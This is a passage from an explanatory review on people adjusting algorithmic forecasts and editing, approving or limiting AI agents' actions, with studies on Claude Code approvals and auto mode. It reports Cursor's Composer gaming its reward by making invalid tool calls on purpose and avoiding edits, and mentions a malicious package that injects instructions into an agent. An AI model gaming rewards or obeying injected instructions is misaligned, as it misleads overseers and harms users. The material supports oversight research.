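Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, repeated the test and compared two kinds of control. Outcome control lets people decide how to use the model's predictions, as Dietvorst's participants did. Process control lets them choose the learning algorithm or the facts it uses. The study replicated only part of the benefit of outcome control. Choosing the algorithm made people more willing to use the model, but choosing the facts didn't, and having both kinds of control worked no better than one. Cheng and Chouldechova also warn that results like these can be hard to reproduce.

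A later replication was more successful. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) had 280 people predict how many bicycles customers would rent in a given hour from the weather, the time and the type of day. The hourly average was 190 bikes, and the model's typical error was about 80.

| Permitted change | Chose the model | Average error, in bikes |
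|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 128 |
| Up to 50 bikes | 74% | 110 |
| Any | No choice, as everyone saw its predictions | 100 |

Half the participants also saw charts showing how the model used each fact. The charts made little difference to how many people chose the model (64% with them and 60% without), so being able to make changes mattered more than getting an explanation.

People who could adjust the model's predictions freely did at least as well here as people whose adjustments were limited. A quarter of the people with a limit chose not to use the model and then never saw its predictions, while everyone who could adjust freely saw them all. In Dietvorst's third study, however, people offered limited adjustment in the second round did better than people offered free adjustment. Limiting adjustments therefore seems to help only if people still use the model.

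Most changes to the bicycle forecasts made them worse, but 68 of the 280 participants beat the model. All but one of them could see its predictions.

### What company records show

Professional forecasters may know things that participants in an experiment don't, such as the date of the next sale. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from three manufacturers (of drugs, food and cleaning products) and a retailer. Software at each company produced a forecast from past sales, and staff could adjust it before it became final. The manufacturers adjusted between 61% and 92% of their forecasts, and the retailer adjusted about 9%.

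An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives errors before and after adjustment, as a percentage of actual sales.

| | Manufacturers, raised | Manufacturers, lowered | Retailer, raised | Retailer, lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error before | 29.1% | 46.9% | 32.1% | 40.9% |
| Average error after | 39.6% | 26.6% | 64.9% | 28.5% |
| Median error before | 20.2% | 20.7% | 21.2% | 25.0% |
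| Median error after | 17.6% | 15.7% | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Changed in the wrong direction | 34% | 28% | 51% | 21% |

Lowering a forecast usually made it more accurate. When manufacturers raised one, the median error fell but the average error rose, because some of the increases were far too large. The most likely reason is that managers were too optimistic about promotions and price cuts, encouraged by their colleagues in sales.

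Large adjustments were more useful than small ones. Among the manufacturers, 74% of the larger increases were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller ones. For decreases, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, suggest that managers make a large change only for a good reason, because their superiors will notice if it goes wrong. Managers seemed to make many of the small changes mainly to show that they had looked at the forecast. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings adjust more of the early forecasts than the later ones because they get tired.

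Managers' adjustments reduced the average error across the three manufacturers by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that if managers had been able to lower forecasts but not raise them, their adjustments would have improved accuracy by more than 20 points. That figure appears to be an average over only the lowered forecasts. Averaged over all the forecasts that managers adjusted, the gain would be about 9 points, still more than twice the actual gain.

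The retailer's results look terrible partly because its staff often raised a forecast from the most likely level of sales to a level that sales would rarely exceed, so that the shops wouldn't run out, but still called the result a forecast. A model trained on these edits would learn to predict too much. Telling people what to estimate may not fully solve this. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which a target for keeping products in stock pushed forecasts up, even though people were told to predict only the most likely sales. In the paper's own experiment with 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters, a high target raised forecasts more when a promotion was on.

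A larger analysis, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found similar results. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of products. Increases were again more likely to do harm, and large decreases were especially likely to help. The analysis found little evidence that forecasters made good use of information the algorithm lacked. They seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or less informative signs.

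### Knowing something the algorithm doesn't

An adjustment can correct something the algorithm missed, but it can also add an error. Suppose a shop's software predicts sales of 200 kettles every week. Actual sales are 30 higher or 30 lower, at random. In one week out of ten, a promotion adds another 100 sales, but the software has no data on promotions.

The manager knows when a promotion is coming but not exactly how well it will work, so she raises the forecast by either 80 or 120. In the other nine weeks she knows nothing extra, but she thinks she sees a pattern in the sales graph and moves the forecast up or down by 20. The table gives the average squared error, which counts large misses more heavily.

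| Who decides | Promotion week | Ordinary week | Average over ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 10,900 | 900 | 1,900 |
| Manager adjusts every week | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Manager adjusts only for promotions | 1,300 | 900 | 940 |

Her adjustments help overall, although nine out of ten make the forecast worse on average. A good correction, made for a promotion, gains 9,600 and a needless one loses 400, so the gain from one promotion offsets the loss from 24 needless changes. If the shop never ran promotions, all her changes would be needless.

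More generally, let *s* be the amount the algorithm misses that a person could know about. She corrects a share *k* of it and adds an unrelated random error of typical size *n*. Her adjustment then reduces the average squared error if

n² < k(2 − k) · s²

If the algorithm's forecast is missing no information, *s* is zero and any change does harm. If information is missing and the manager adds no random error, even a partial correction helps a lot. A manager who stays anchored to the forecast and closes only 40% of the gap still removes 64% of the squared error that came from the missing information. But if she corrects by more than twice the right amount, she does harm even without random error, as some of the manufacturers' optimistic increases did.

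Field evidence suggests that the value of an override depends on what the person knows. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a car-parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but increased it for products whose sales were still growing. The losses came from mature and declining products. A tool has little sales history to learn from when a product is new, so a merchant who knows the market can add more then than later, when the merchant's opinion is more likely to be noise.

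People don't necessarily save their overrides for cases where they know more than the model. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* reports that the odds of a manager overriding a model were only 10% higher for a brand new product than for a five-year-old part.

Another field experiment, at a spare-parts chain, found the opposite overall effect. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, merchants could change the forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, which raised profitability by 4.92% on average compared with full automation. Changing an input may be safer than overriding a decision because the merchant adds what she knows about demand and the algorithm still does the rest of the calculation. This is only a guess, since the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

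As algorithms use more kinds of data, people have fewer facts to add. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied planners who could adjust an AI system's demand forecasts. According to KLU's article about the research, *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, the planners changed about 5% of the forecasts, and only half of those changes helped. Planners sometimes adjusted for the weather or a discount when the AI had already included it, so they counted it twice. A screen that lists what the forecast already includes might prevent some of these mistakes.

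Planners also react to the AI's errors. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* summarises two laboratory experiments and a field study with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer. After poor performance, managers made larger adjustments to AI forecasts than to those from a traditional system. A bad forecast last month may be a reason to check this month's more carefully, but it doesn't show what the new figure should be.

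People can also help by interpreting information the software already has. In experiments reported in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people improved on a language model's recommendations for ordering stock. They responded to sudden changes in demand and ordered fewer blazers for summer and more for autumn. Some orders never arrived, but the standard formula kept counting them as stock in transit. Both people and the language model could notice this and order more. People therefore helped in the same ways that the language model had improved on the formula, and they might have less to correct with a better model.

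### Limiting the size of an edit

Dietvorst and colleagues recommend letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts by a limited amount, because this makes them more willing to use the algorithm and prevents large mistakes. This approach worked well for forecasts of test scores, where participants had only the nine facts that the model had already used. Large changes were therefore mostly noise, and limiting them lost no information.

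The same rule would work badly in the kettle shop. Suppose the manager can't change a forecast by more than 25. The rule allows all her needless changes of 20, but she can raise the forecast by only 25 for a promotion that adds 100 sales. The average squared error is then about 1,820, hardly better than the 1,900 from the software alone. The opposite rule, which ignores changes smaller than 25, would reduce the error to 940.

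The company records somewhat support this opposite rule, because the manufacturers' smaller changes were the least reliable. But large increases caused some of the worst errors, so a company might limit increases more tightly than decreases. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that a tight limit may not improve accuracy when forecasters have important information the algorithm lacks.

A tight limit is even riskier when the AI can make large errors. At the online shop, the AI proposed a refund of $120 when the correct amount was $45. If the overseer could change a refund by no more than 10%, she could reduce it only to $108, and the shop would still overpay by $63. She would also need at least the power to reject the proposal.

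Software can prompt people for a reason when they make a large edit, instead of forbidding it. Fildes and Goodwin recommend that forecasters record a reason for every adjustment, so they can later check which kinds of reason led to better forecasts. In their survey, 69% of companies said they did this, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did it effectively. A written reason would help a manager's colleagues tell a planned promotion from a hunch about the sales graph. Software could also require stronger evidence for increases, where optimism does the most damage.

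Another option is to let people edit freely and then correct the bias in their edits. If a manager's increases are usually twice as large as they should be, software can halve the next one. Fildes and colleagues found in their 2025 analysis that a procedure for removing bias from adjusted forecasts made them more accurate. This kind of correction requires a record of past outcomes. Forecasters get outcomes every week or month, but a shop may never find out whether a refund was right. The correction would also shrink the one increase in ten that was fully justified, unless the manager could explain why that case was different.

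## How people change the proposals of deployed agents

An agent's proposal is often an action that software will carry out as soon as a person agrees, so any correction has to reach the software before the action runs. The agent also has to be told about the change, or it will continue as if its original action had run.

### How an edit reaches the agent

A language model acts through tool calls. It writes the name of a tool and the values to use, called arguments, and ordinary software then runs the tool. In the kettle example, the agent's call would name a refund tool and give the order number and the amount, $120. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide for developers who build agents, explains how a person can step in:

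1. The model writes a tool call.
2. The software compares the call with a policy that the developer has written. The policy lists the tools that need review and the responses a reviewer may give for each.
3. If the call needs review, the software pauses the agent and saves its state, so that the agent can resume whenever the reviewer answers.
4. The reviewer approves, edits, rejects or responds.
5. The software runs the approved or edited call, or skips it, and tells the model what happened.

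| Reviewer's choice | What happens to the $120 refund | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | It goes through | The tool's normal result |
| Edit to $45 | The tool refunds $45 | A note that a person replaced the call, the call that ran, and its result |
| Reject | Nothing runs | An error with the reviewer's reason, or a standard message not to retry |
| Respond | Nothing runs | The reviewer's message, as if the tool had returned it |

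LangChain intends the last option for tools that only ask a person something. If a reviewer used it to block the refund, the model would treat their message as a sign that the refund had succeeded.

The note after an edit matters because the model's message still contains the call for $120. LangChain advises reviewers to make only small edits, since a large one may lead the model to reconsider its approach, run the tool again or do something unexpected. For example, an agent that had decided the customer was owed $120 might see that only $45 had gone out and refund the other $75. The standard note tells the model that the change was deliberate and that it shouldn't repeat the original call. This makes a second refund less likely, but the note itself can't block one.

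The software checks only the form of an edit, so it refuses one that leaves out a required value but would accept $450 from a reviewer who meant to type $45. Developers can also prevent reviewers from editing certain actions. In LangChain's example, the reviewer may edit a call that writes a file but may only approve or reject a database command.

Replacing an action is becoming harder. In LangChain's current default mode, a reviewer can switch a call to a different tool, so they could turn the refund into an order for a new kettle. A newer mode, which LangChain recommends and plans to make the default, lets the reviewer change only the arguments. A reviewer who wanted a different action would have to reject the call, explain why, and wait for the agent to propose it.

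### Editing drafts and plans

Users can easily change an amount in a tool call, but not a whole email. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) describes software that moves this editing from the terminal, the plain text window in which many agents run, to a web page. There the user can rewrite or delete one paragraph of an email, reorder the steps of a plan, add a condition to a step, or approve only some parts of a code change. The user can also correct the notes the agent keeps between sessions.

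In one demonstration of AgentClick, an agent planned the training of an image classifier, and the user added conditions to two of the steps, such as saving a copy of the model every ten rounds. In another, the user asked for a lighter style with emoji in one email, and the agent used that style in its next email too. AgentClick can save such preferences in a file that the agent reads in later sessions. CIPHER is similar, but its model has to infer the user's preferences, whereas AgentClick's users state them. Both risk applying a preference too widely. For example, emoji that suit a colleague may not suit a customer with a complaint.

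Zhuang and colleagues offer three demonstrations but no controlled study, so they don't show whether the web page helps people catch errors. AgentClick's pause is also weaker than LangChain's, because it relies on written instructions telling the agent to submit its proposals and wait. AgentClick doesn't alter the agent's software, so an agent that failed to follow the instructions could skip the review.

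Cursor, a code editor, lets programmers edit its built-in agent's plan before the agent writes any code. According to Cursor's *Plan Mode*, the agent asks clarifying questions, reads the relevant code and writes a plan. The programmer changes the plan through chat or by editing it as a text file, then clicks a button to have the agent build it.

Editing the file helps only if the agent reads the new version. In *Models ignore manual plan edits*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, a user says the agent saved some documents to the old locations even though the user had corrected them in the plan. One report doesn't show how common the fault was, and Cursor may have fixed it since. A likely cause is that the agent's conversation still contained the original plan. LangChain's note is meant to solve the same problem for single tool calls.

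Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar planning mode that blocks changes to files until the user approves a plan. The main argument for reviewing at this stage, given in Anthropic's course material, is that changing the approach still only requires editing a document.

### Limits set in advance

An overseer can also narrow what an agent may do before it proposes anything. The simplest limit is a permitted folder. In one of LangChain's examples, the agent may write files inside a work folder without asking, and the software pauses it when it tries to write elsewhere. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a Claude Code setting that makes the agent ask before it runs recognised commands that read files outside its working folders, even in modes that otherwise skip such questions.

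LangChain's sample rule checks how a file's path begins, so it would treat "/workspace/../payroll.csv" as inside the work folder, although the two dots lead back out of it. A developer who copied it would need to work out the full path before applying the rule. Agents can also hand parts of a task to helper agents. LangChain lets developers give these helpers their own review settings, which override the main agent's, so developers have to check that each limit also covers the helpers.

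Permissions can also differ in how long they last. Approving a tool call permits only that call, so the next refund needs a new approval. Claude Code also offers a "don't ask again" button that makes a permission permanent, which people often prefer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026, 62% of users had either clicked that button for shell commands (typed commands the agent uses to operate a computer) or used a mode that skips permission checks. About half of those using the command-line version had written rules allowing some shell commands in advance, and at least 48% of the people with such rules had made one so broad that it allowed almost anything. For example, a rule that permits any Python program lets the agent delete files or send them to a stranger, even though the rule sounds narrow.

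A spending cap is the natural limit for agents that spend money. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) argue that lasting permissions need budget limits, conditions for renewal and a way to revoke them. They also warn that individually permitted actions can add up to a result that isn't permitted. If a shop caps each refund at $50, for example, the agent can still pay out $120 on one order in three instalments, so the shop also needs a cap per order. At 200 refunds a day, a fault that affected all of them could cost the shop $10,000 under the $50 cap alone. A daily budget of $1,000 would limit the loss to that amount. With all these caps in place, the agent could still send a $45 refund to the wrong customer.

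### How people review Claude Code's actions

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these requests, though it makes the product and has a commercial interest in letting the agent work with fewer interruptions. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless.

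Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also tested the same commands in auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The counts below are calculated from the totals Anthropic gives.

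| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 89%. Using both together would have stopped 89.6%, less than one percentage point more than auto mode alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since testers approved most of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh.

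These testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also doesn't say how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in this test, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The experiment measured only whether people approved the command, so it doesn't show whether being able to edit it would have made them more alert.

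Anthropic then looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to data use. A model graded how much harm each session did and how clearly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and the comparison leaves out every session that the safety systems didn't flag.

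Based on these tests, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026. The main reasons it gave were that constant requests had turned approval into a habit and that the interruptions kept the agent from working alone for long. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode can go back to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

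In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to confirm every few steps doesn't make them safe. But Willison also points out that auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its requests to act. People evidently do more than click through plans, but the rejections don't show that they find the errors, since they may only want a different approach. In the experiment by He and colleagues, few people distrusted faulty plans.

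### Stepping in while the agent works

Some users stop approving actions and watch the agent instead. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which predates the change of default, newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from the user's request until the agent stops.

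Anthropic interprets this as a change of method as users gain experience, from checking each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Part of the rise may be automatic, because people who approve every action can stop the agent by refusing one, so they have less need to interrupt it. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more confident from the start.

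Interrupting an agent can partly serve the same purpose as editing its proposal. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause, and the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But an interruption comes after the agent has begun to act, so it works best if the user can undo what has already happened. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible, but it gives emailing a customer as an example, which the shop's refund agent would do often.

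### Where developers make their changes

Usage records show when people step in but contain little about the work they do before the agent starts or after it finishes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who used coding agents at work. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews revealed four forms of oversight.

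| Form of oversight | What developers did | How they changed the agent's work |
|---|---|---|
| A priori control | Wrote standing instructions and listed forbidden actions | Narrowed it before there was a proposal |
| Co-planning | Drafted a plan with the agent and split the task into small parts | Edited the plan, or wrote a key piece of code for the agent to follow |
| Real-time monitoring | Glanced at the agent's log, but rarely | Occasionally paused or redirected it, or stopped it and started again |
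| Post hoc review | Read the finished code and ran tests | Edited the code or asked the agent to fix it |

Developers made most of their edits before the agent started or after it finished. They put effort into the plan because changing a design early was easier than changing code later. Correcting the agent while it was working often failed. One developer found that the agent didn't get back on track even when given the right information, and had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

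One developer spent quite some time trying to change a font size in finished code, because the agent had written it and the developer didn't know it well. Asking the agent to make the correction avoids this problem, but developers then felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. A direct edit leaves the rest of the code alone, which is an advantage over rejecting the code with a comment.

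To save time, several developers judged the finished work by the plan, assuming the agent had followed it. That check would have missed the error in the Cursor bug report, where the user's corrected plan would have looked fine while the documents went to the wrong place. Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, even though some of these developers had the agent run the tests and report the results.

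The interviews took place in July and August 2025. Most of the tasks were small, which may be why few developers watched the agent as it worked. Agents now take on much longer jobs. Dhanorkar and colleagues also relied on people's descriptions of their own work, so the study can't show how many errors any of the four forms caught.

### Training on what users keep

A coding tool can learn from which suggestions its users accept and which changes stay in their code, without asking them to label anything. Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next change and suggests it, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how the company used reinforcement learning to train the model on these responses.

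In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent unless *p* is above 0.25. This is Horvitz's rule for when a system should act, with a benefit of 0.75 and a cost of 0.25. The difference is that Cursor's model learns to apply the threshold from experience and nobody has to calculate *p*.

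The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mostly learned to leave out suggestions people didn't want. Users only accept or reject each suggestion, but Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

Composer, Cursor's agent for larger jobs, gives its users more ways to react. They can keep its changes, rework or delete them later, or write back to complain. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes turning these responses into rewards and releasing a retrained version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and users may have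 been more satisfied partly because the agent was faster. The test also can't show whether the model learned more from users' later changes than it would have from acceptance alone.

Composer's training went wrong twice. At first, Cursor discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The share of its responses that included edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

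In both cases, Composer did better by avoiding a judgment than by risking a bad one. Tab's reward also favors avoiding a judgment, but this is useful for Tab because its suggestions are unrequested, whereas Composer's users had asked for the work. According to the theory of learning from edits, a model might reduce corrections by making its errors harder to notice. Composer reduced them by proposing less.

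Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a simulated test because they are trying to get something done. That is true of faults users notice, but a security flaw that nobody spots can stay in the code for months and would look like a success by this measure. Cursor tests each new version before releasing it, which may reveal some of these problems.

### What the EU AI Act requires

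Article 14 of the EU AI Act will soon set minimum powers for people who oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers will have to design these systems so that overseers can decide not to use them, can disregard, override or reverse their output, and can interrupt them with a stop button or something similar.

The article doesn't mention editing. An overseer who replaces an output with her own decision is clearly overriding it, and changing part of it is arguably a smaller override. But a system with no edit button could probably comply if the overseer could set its output aside and decide the case herself. Under the article, overseers should also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on AI. Anthropic's test suggests that this will be harder to achieve than providing a stop button.

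An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Article 14 duty to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). An ordinary coding or refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so its developer may never have to follow Article 14.

### Reviewing plans and limits instead of single actions

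Suppose the shop's agent proposes 200 refunds a day and a member of staff spends 15 seconds on each. The review takes 50 minutes, and if she is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, she still misses most of the serious errors. Letting her edit every refund would only add to the work. Zhu and Cai warn that people get used to approval requests and start approving them without checking. They add that the published tests of Magentic-UI, the Microsoft agent from the earlier user studies, don't show that frequent approvals keep working over long periods or at high volume.

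Editing a plan takes less work than correcting actions one by one, because one correction can affect dozens of later actions. It also lets the overseer change the agent's approach before there is any damage to undo. But a mistaken edit can affect just as many actions, and in He and colleagues' experiment people spoiled correct plans more reliably than they repaired faulty ones. A plan also can't cover facts that the agent discovers later. For example, the approved plan gives the agent no guidance if it opens the order and finds that the customer has already had a refund.

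Limits don't depend on anyone's attention. A $50 cap works as well on the five-hundredth refund as on the first. Willison favours limits, and wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. He gives the example of a malicious software package with instructions for the agent to download some files before running a test. The request looks routine, and he doubts that any automatic reviewer would reliably recognise it as an attack, but an agent that can't reach private data can't leak it. Tight limits also block useful work, which is presumably why so many of Claude Code's users wrote rules that allow almost anything.

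Limits can also determine which actions a person needs to see. The shop could let the agent refund up to the price of the faulty item, block any refund larger than the whole order, and send everything in between to a member of staff who can change the amount. If she then had 10 refunds a day to review, she could spend five minutes on each in the same 50 minutes.

Nobody has shown that she would catch most of the errors if she received fewer requests. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even before they had seen many requests, so reducing the number may not be enough. She would probably also need help finding the fault, such as seeing the kettle's price beside the proposed refund. The software could also ask her for a reason. Being asked for one led the students in Tao and colleagues' experiment to reject more of the flawed suggestions.
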